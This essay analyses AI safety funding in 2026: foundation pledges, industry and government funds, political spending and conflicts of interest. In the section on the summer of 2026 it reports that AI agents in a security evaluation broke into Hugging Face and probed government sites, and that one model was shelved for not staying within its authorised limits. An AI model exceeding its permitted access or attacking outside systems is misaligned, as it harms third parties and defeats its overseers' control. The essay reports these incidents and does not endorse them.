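| Long-term pledge for AI resilience and disease research together | $25bn | restated June 2026 |
| Pledge for one year, all programmes | $1bn | March 2026 |
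| AI resilience grants in preparation | over $130m | June 2026 |
| Grant commitments approved, all programmes | $1bn | December 2026 |
| Money paid out, all programmes | several hundred million dollars | December 2026 |

*OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) reports the one-year pledge, and TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* gives the December figures. If the promise was to approve $1 billion, the foundation kept it early, though it had not yet paid out that much.

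Most of the billion is for things other than safety research. According to an interview reposted by Lifeboat Foundation, $100 million is for Alzheimer's disease and $250 million is for research on AI and the economy. Another $125 million or more will pay for medical datasets, according to *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026). *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) announces $50 million for 163 local nonprofits, including arts groups and community newspapers. Together these come to at least $525 million. None of this spending makes an AI system less likely to escape control, though it may all go to good causes.

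The OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the remaining category, AI resilience. His *Resilience in the age of AI* divides it into preventing engineered pandemics, securing important computer systems, making AI models safe, and studying how AI affects young people. If the four areas shared $130 million equally, model safety would get about $33 million. Manifund expects the foundation's safety-related giving for 2026 to reach $250 million, but as of 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the grants it described in June.

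American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5 per cent of their assets each year. The rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which does not count as a private foundation, but at that rate it would give away more than $8 billion a year. The difficulty of selling so many shares in a private company is a fair reason for a slow start, though it becomes a weaker one once investors can easily buy the shares.

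### What developers pay for together

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry association, set up a joint AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. Manifund reports that the fund distributed most of this in 2024 and 2025, announced no grants in 2026 and appears to be winding down. The industry's joint giving over three years was about as large as Tsimerman's first grant.

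Olson would have predicted this result for a voluntary fund among rivals. Each developer also does its own safety work, so developers may care more about safety than this result suggests. Zaremba describes their spending on that work as substantial but gives no figure. Any figure would depend on what the company counted, since some work, such as stopping a model from deleting a customer's files, makes the model both safer and easier to sell.

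Companies have joined other pooled funds on a modest scale. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million run by the British government's AI Security Institute. The backers have not published their individual shares. Google DeepMind and several partners, including a British government research agency, offered up to $10 million in 2026 for research on how groups of AI agents behave.

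Some corporate gifts are not in cash. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British safety and security researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years. This saves $50 million a year for researchers who would otherwise have to buy the computing power, but providing it costs Nvidia considerably less because it makes the chips.

Governments fund AI safety institutes that companies cannot easily replace, since a public body can test a model without having a financial stake in its success. Britain announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its institute. In the United States, two federal research agencies working with the government's AI testing centre have offered universities awards of about $1.5 million each for work on understanding and controlling AI. Taxpayers bear these costs, so the political elite who approve the spending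 pay little of it themselves, like the members of Parliament who approved London's sewers.

### One dollar in 390

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is about $390 on data centres, chips and other equipment for every dollar that the funders on Manifund's list expected to give, down from about $720 in 2025. Philanthropic funding for safety is therefore growing faster than the industry's investment, but from a much smaller base.

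The comparison is rough because some of the equipment serves ordinary cloud customers, and it will last for years. Safety research also needs people more than buildings, so nobody should expect the two amounts to match. Yet the expected gifts are well under 1 per cent of the annual sum that is plausible for the United States alone under Jones's calculations, and developers' unpublished internal budgets would have to be enormous to make up the difference.

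Anthropic's finances show how much an AI developer can commit to something it needs. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned public share sale, became available in October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calculates that the company has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power and has $131 billion on hand. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the company also committed $200 million to work with governments on the economic disruption AI may cause. That money serves a public purpose, though not the prevention of catastrophes, and equals about one four-thousandth of the computing commitments.

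### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Other developers, including Anthropic, then disclosed breaches by their own systems. These breaches were the closest the AI industry had come to an accident like Three Mile Island, so they are an early test of whether a shock makes developers spend more on safety.

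The developers acted within weeks, mostly by giving up time. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

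OpenAI announced a wider pause in late September after further incidents. It said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

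Neither company has put a price on these steps. As a rough estimate, if each of Anthropic's 150 engineers costs $1 million a year, moving them means giving up about $150 million worth of other work a year. That is roughly half a per cent of the company's annual revenue at the rate it earned in the first half of 2026.

Idle computers could cost more. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, a rival that also rents out computing power, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, which it expects in December. If a pause left a tenth of that capacity unused for three weeks, Anthropic would waste a little over $200 million. But it would probably use the computers for something else, such as serving customers, and the main drawback would be falling behind its rivals.

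OpenAI's pauses were too small to slow its overall spending. It paused in the second half of the year, and CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes a surge in spending during those months.

### Whom the pauses protected

The agents had attacked outsiders, so stopping their training protected people who had no say in that training. It also protected OpenAI from more victims, lawsuits and official inquiries. Protecting the public and protecting itself call for the same decision as long as the company expects to be held responsible for the harm.

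Anthropic's transfer of engineers is harder to classify. Better security makes a dangerous model harder to steal, which benefits everyone, but it also protects the company's most valuable property from rivals. Reliability and privacy matter mainly to paying customers. The number of engineers assigned to each task is unknown, so counting all 150 as a contribution to public safety would be a mistake.

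OpenAI gave up sales when it shelved a finished model, which looks like the clearest sacrifice. The sacrifice was smaller because the company could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had started to release only a few weeks earlier. DuPont was in a similar position when it gave up CFCs with substitutes on the way. A model that exceeds its instructions would also soon have driven customers away from OpenAI.

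The incidents therefore changed what developers did, at least for a while. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when to start again, and OpenAI's first pause did not prevent the incidents that led to its second. The incidents have not so far led to a permanent body with the power to inspect every developer, like the one nuclear operators created for their industry within nine months.

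The Hugging Face attack's effect on donors is less clear. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Its giving had already doubled the year before, and it had simplified its approvals in the spring. It attributes the increase mainly to the speed of AI progress and the prospect of more donors, and mentions the attack only because a Redwood researcher helped to investigate it. The organisation can now decide within two weeks, though, so the attack could still have contributed to the increase.

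The incidents more clearly influenced the subjects that funders chose. In September the data company Mercor offered $5 million for safety research, and its listed interests included "sandbox escape", in which an AI system gets out of its test environment. In October OpenAI agreed to work with a Polish research institute on testing and safeguards, although The Standard's *OpenAI and Poland NASK collaborate on AI safety research* gives no sum. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now offers a prize of $5 million to $20 million to whoever starts independently supervised inspections between rival laboratories. Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million. The prize is meant to create something like INPO for the AI industry, and the need for a philanthropist to fund it suggests that developers are far from setting one up themselves.

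### Slowing down together

Few developers will slow down much if their rivals don't. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among developers on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Employees argued for the same cause in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with Amodei that development needs to be paced and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators.

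Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that it will slow down, which would cost it more, only if the whole industry does. That position is reasonable for a developer that believes a less careful rival would take the lead, but it is also convenient, because Anthropic may never have to slow down.

The prospectus gives some idea of what Anthropic would lose by slowing down. Mowshowitz concludes that the company's central plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. It will also owe SpaceXAI $3.1 billion a month, more than its average monthly revenue of about $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue has been growing fast, so Anthropic can probably afford the contract, but such large fixed payments make a year of lower sales much harder to accept than they would be for a company that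 rents computers by the week.

Anthropic had already given up an earlier promise under this pressure. When it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. Mengesha had noticed a similar weakness in the company's proposals, which allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without them. Such a rule openly reflects competition, but if every developer adopted it, the least careful one would set the standard for all.

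Mengesha adds that companies also dislike precise triggers because a vague promise lets managers decide later and gives them something to bargain with in talks with regulators. A precise trigger can also go off by mistake, and each false alarm makes the next alarm harder to obey. Anthropic paused some training that summer, months after dropping its pledge, so a company that removes a promise may still pause, but outsiders can't know in advance when it will.

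Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, saw less need for an agreement. In September he implied that the industry as a whole did not have to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Meta's delay shows that a company can act alone when the danger is in its own product, but a delay like this does nothing about the danger from other companies' products.

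### An accord and a law

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump signed a White House accord on advanced AI with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for advanced AI. NDTV Profit, in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), reports that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding.

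All six can easily afford auditors. Suppose an audit costs $20 million a year and delaying a model by three months costs $5 billion in lost sales. If its rivals cheat, a company that keeps its word loses far more from a delay than from an audit, so it isn't surprising that the signatories agreed to audits and left out delays. Trump opposes slowing AI, and on the day of the signing he promised never to "stifle" it (the Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*).

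Mengesha would still see some value in the accord. He argues that while no institution is strong enough to enforce promises, we should compare a voluntary arrangement with no arrangement at all, and that knowing how other companies will respond can make cooperation easier. If an auditor finds that one company's controls are real, that company's rivals have one less excuse for neglecting their own, but only if the auditor reports something they can see.

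Illinois requires audits of AI developers by law. A legal duty solves the free-rider problem better than an accord does because a company cannot drop out when the audit becomes inconvenient. But a state can bind only the developers within its jurisdiction, and requiring audits doesn't by itself require anyone to pay to fix the problems that auditors find.

### Paying for politicians

A donor who wants every developer to pay can also try to change the law. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. An opposing group, Leading the Future, which is against strict state rules on AI, had launched in August 2025 with over $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. These figures exclude any money either side raised later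 for the November elections.

Political spending can raise more money for safety than it costs. Suppose a law would make developers spend an extra $5 billion a year on safety. A $20 million gift that made the law one percentage point more likely to pass would add $50 million a year to expected safety spending, more than twice what the same gift would buy directly. Opponents can make the same calculation, because each percentage point they take off the law's chances would save the developers together an expected $50 million a year.

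Political gifts, even those in favour of regulation, don't belong in the total for safety because they pay for influence, which the other side's gifts may cancel. The backers of Leading the Future initially committed about ten times as much to it as developers had put into their joint safety fund. This suggests that the industry's wealthier members can organise a shared fund when they expect it to protect their profits.

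### Buying a good name

Critics suspect that some safety funding is really public relations. Anthropic's prospectus is open to this criticism. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 mentions of the "Company Purpose" in the 318-page document, along with a warning that the company may not achieve it. The columnist also thinks the rules that large AI companies prefer are close to self-regulation.

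Anthropic's prospectus has nearly 100 pages of risks, including human extinction. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports a warning that the damages from a catastrophe might be too large to insure. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, so these pages are weak evidence of what Anthropic will pay to reduce them. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus, thinks it understates both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because the company wants to look like a normal business. If he is right, the company's reputation with investors conflicts with its reputation among people who fear AI.

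Investors who wanted more caution could do little to get it, because the founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters through a single special share. A trust with no financial interest in the company will choose most of the directors, but Mowshowitz doubts that the trust works as a safety body.

The OpenAI Foundation has a more serious conflict of interest, because almost all its wealth is its stake in OpenAI. If it funded research that led to stricter rules, and those rules lowered OpenAI's value by 1 per cent, the foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, more than all the grants it approved in its first year of large-scale giving. Nobody has shown that this conflict has influenced a grant, though only unusually independent staff would never think about it.

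Other funders evidently take conflicts of interest seriously. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving has begun to invest in AI and biosecurity companies, and by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports. Mercor's fund has a narrower rule that excludes small companies that sell AI training data. Mercor sells such data itself, so the rule mostly excludes its competitors.

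Sponsors with mixed motives can still fund good work. The German industrialists who built waterworks may have wanted water for their factories, but their neighbours could drink it too. A published method for detecting deception in an AI system is useful to every developer because other researchers can test whether it works, whatever the sponsor hoped to gain. A company that funds safety research to improve its image also has some reason to make sure the research is good, since a scandal would undo the improvement.

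This defence is weaker for inspections, because outsiders cannot easily repeat a test on a model that only OpenAI has and must trust the tester. OpenAI says its foundation wants to support independent testing and stronger industry standards. A tester whose next grant depends on the foundation may hesitate to publish a damaging result about OpenAI, even if nobody asks it not to. Public contracts that guaranteed several years of funding and the right to publish would do much to answer this objection, as would a list of grant recipients.
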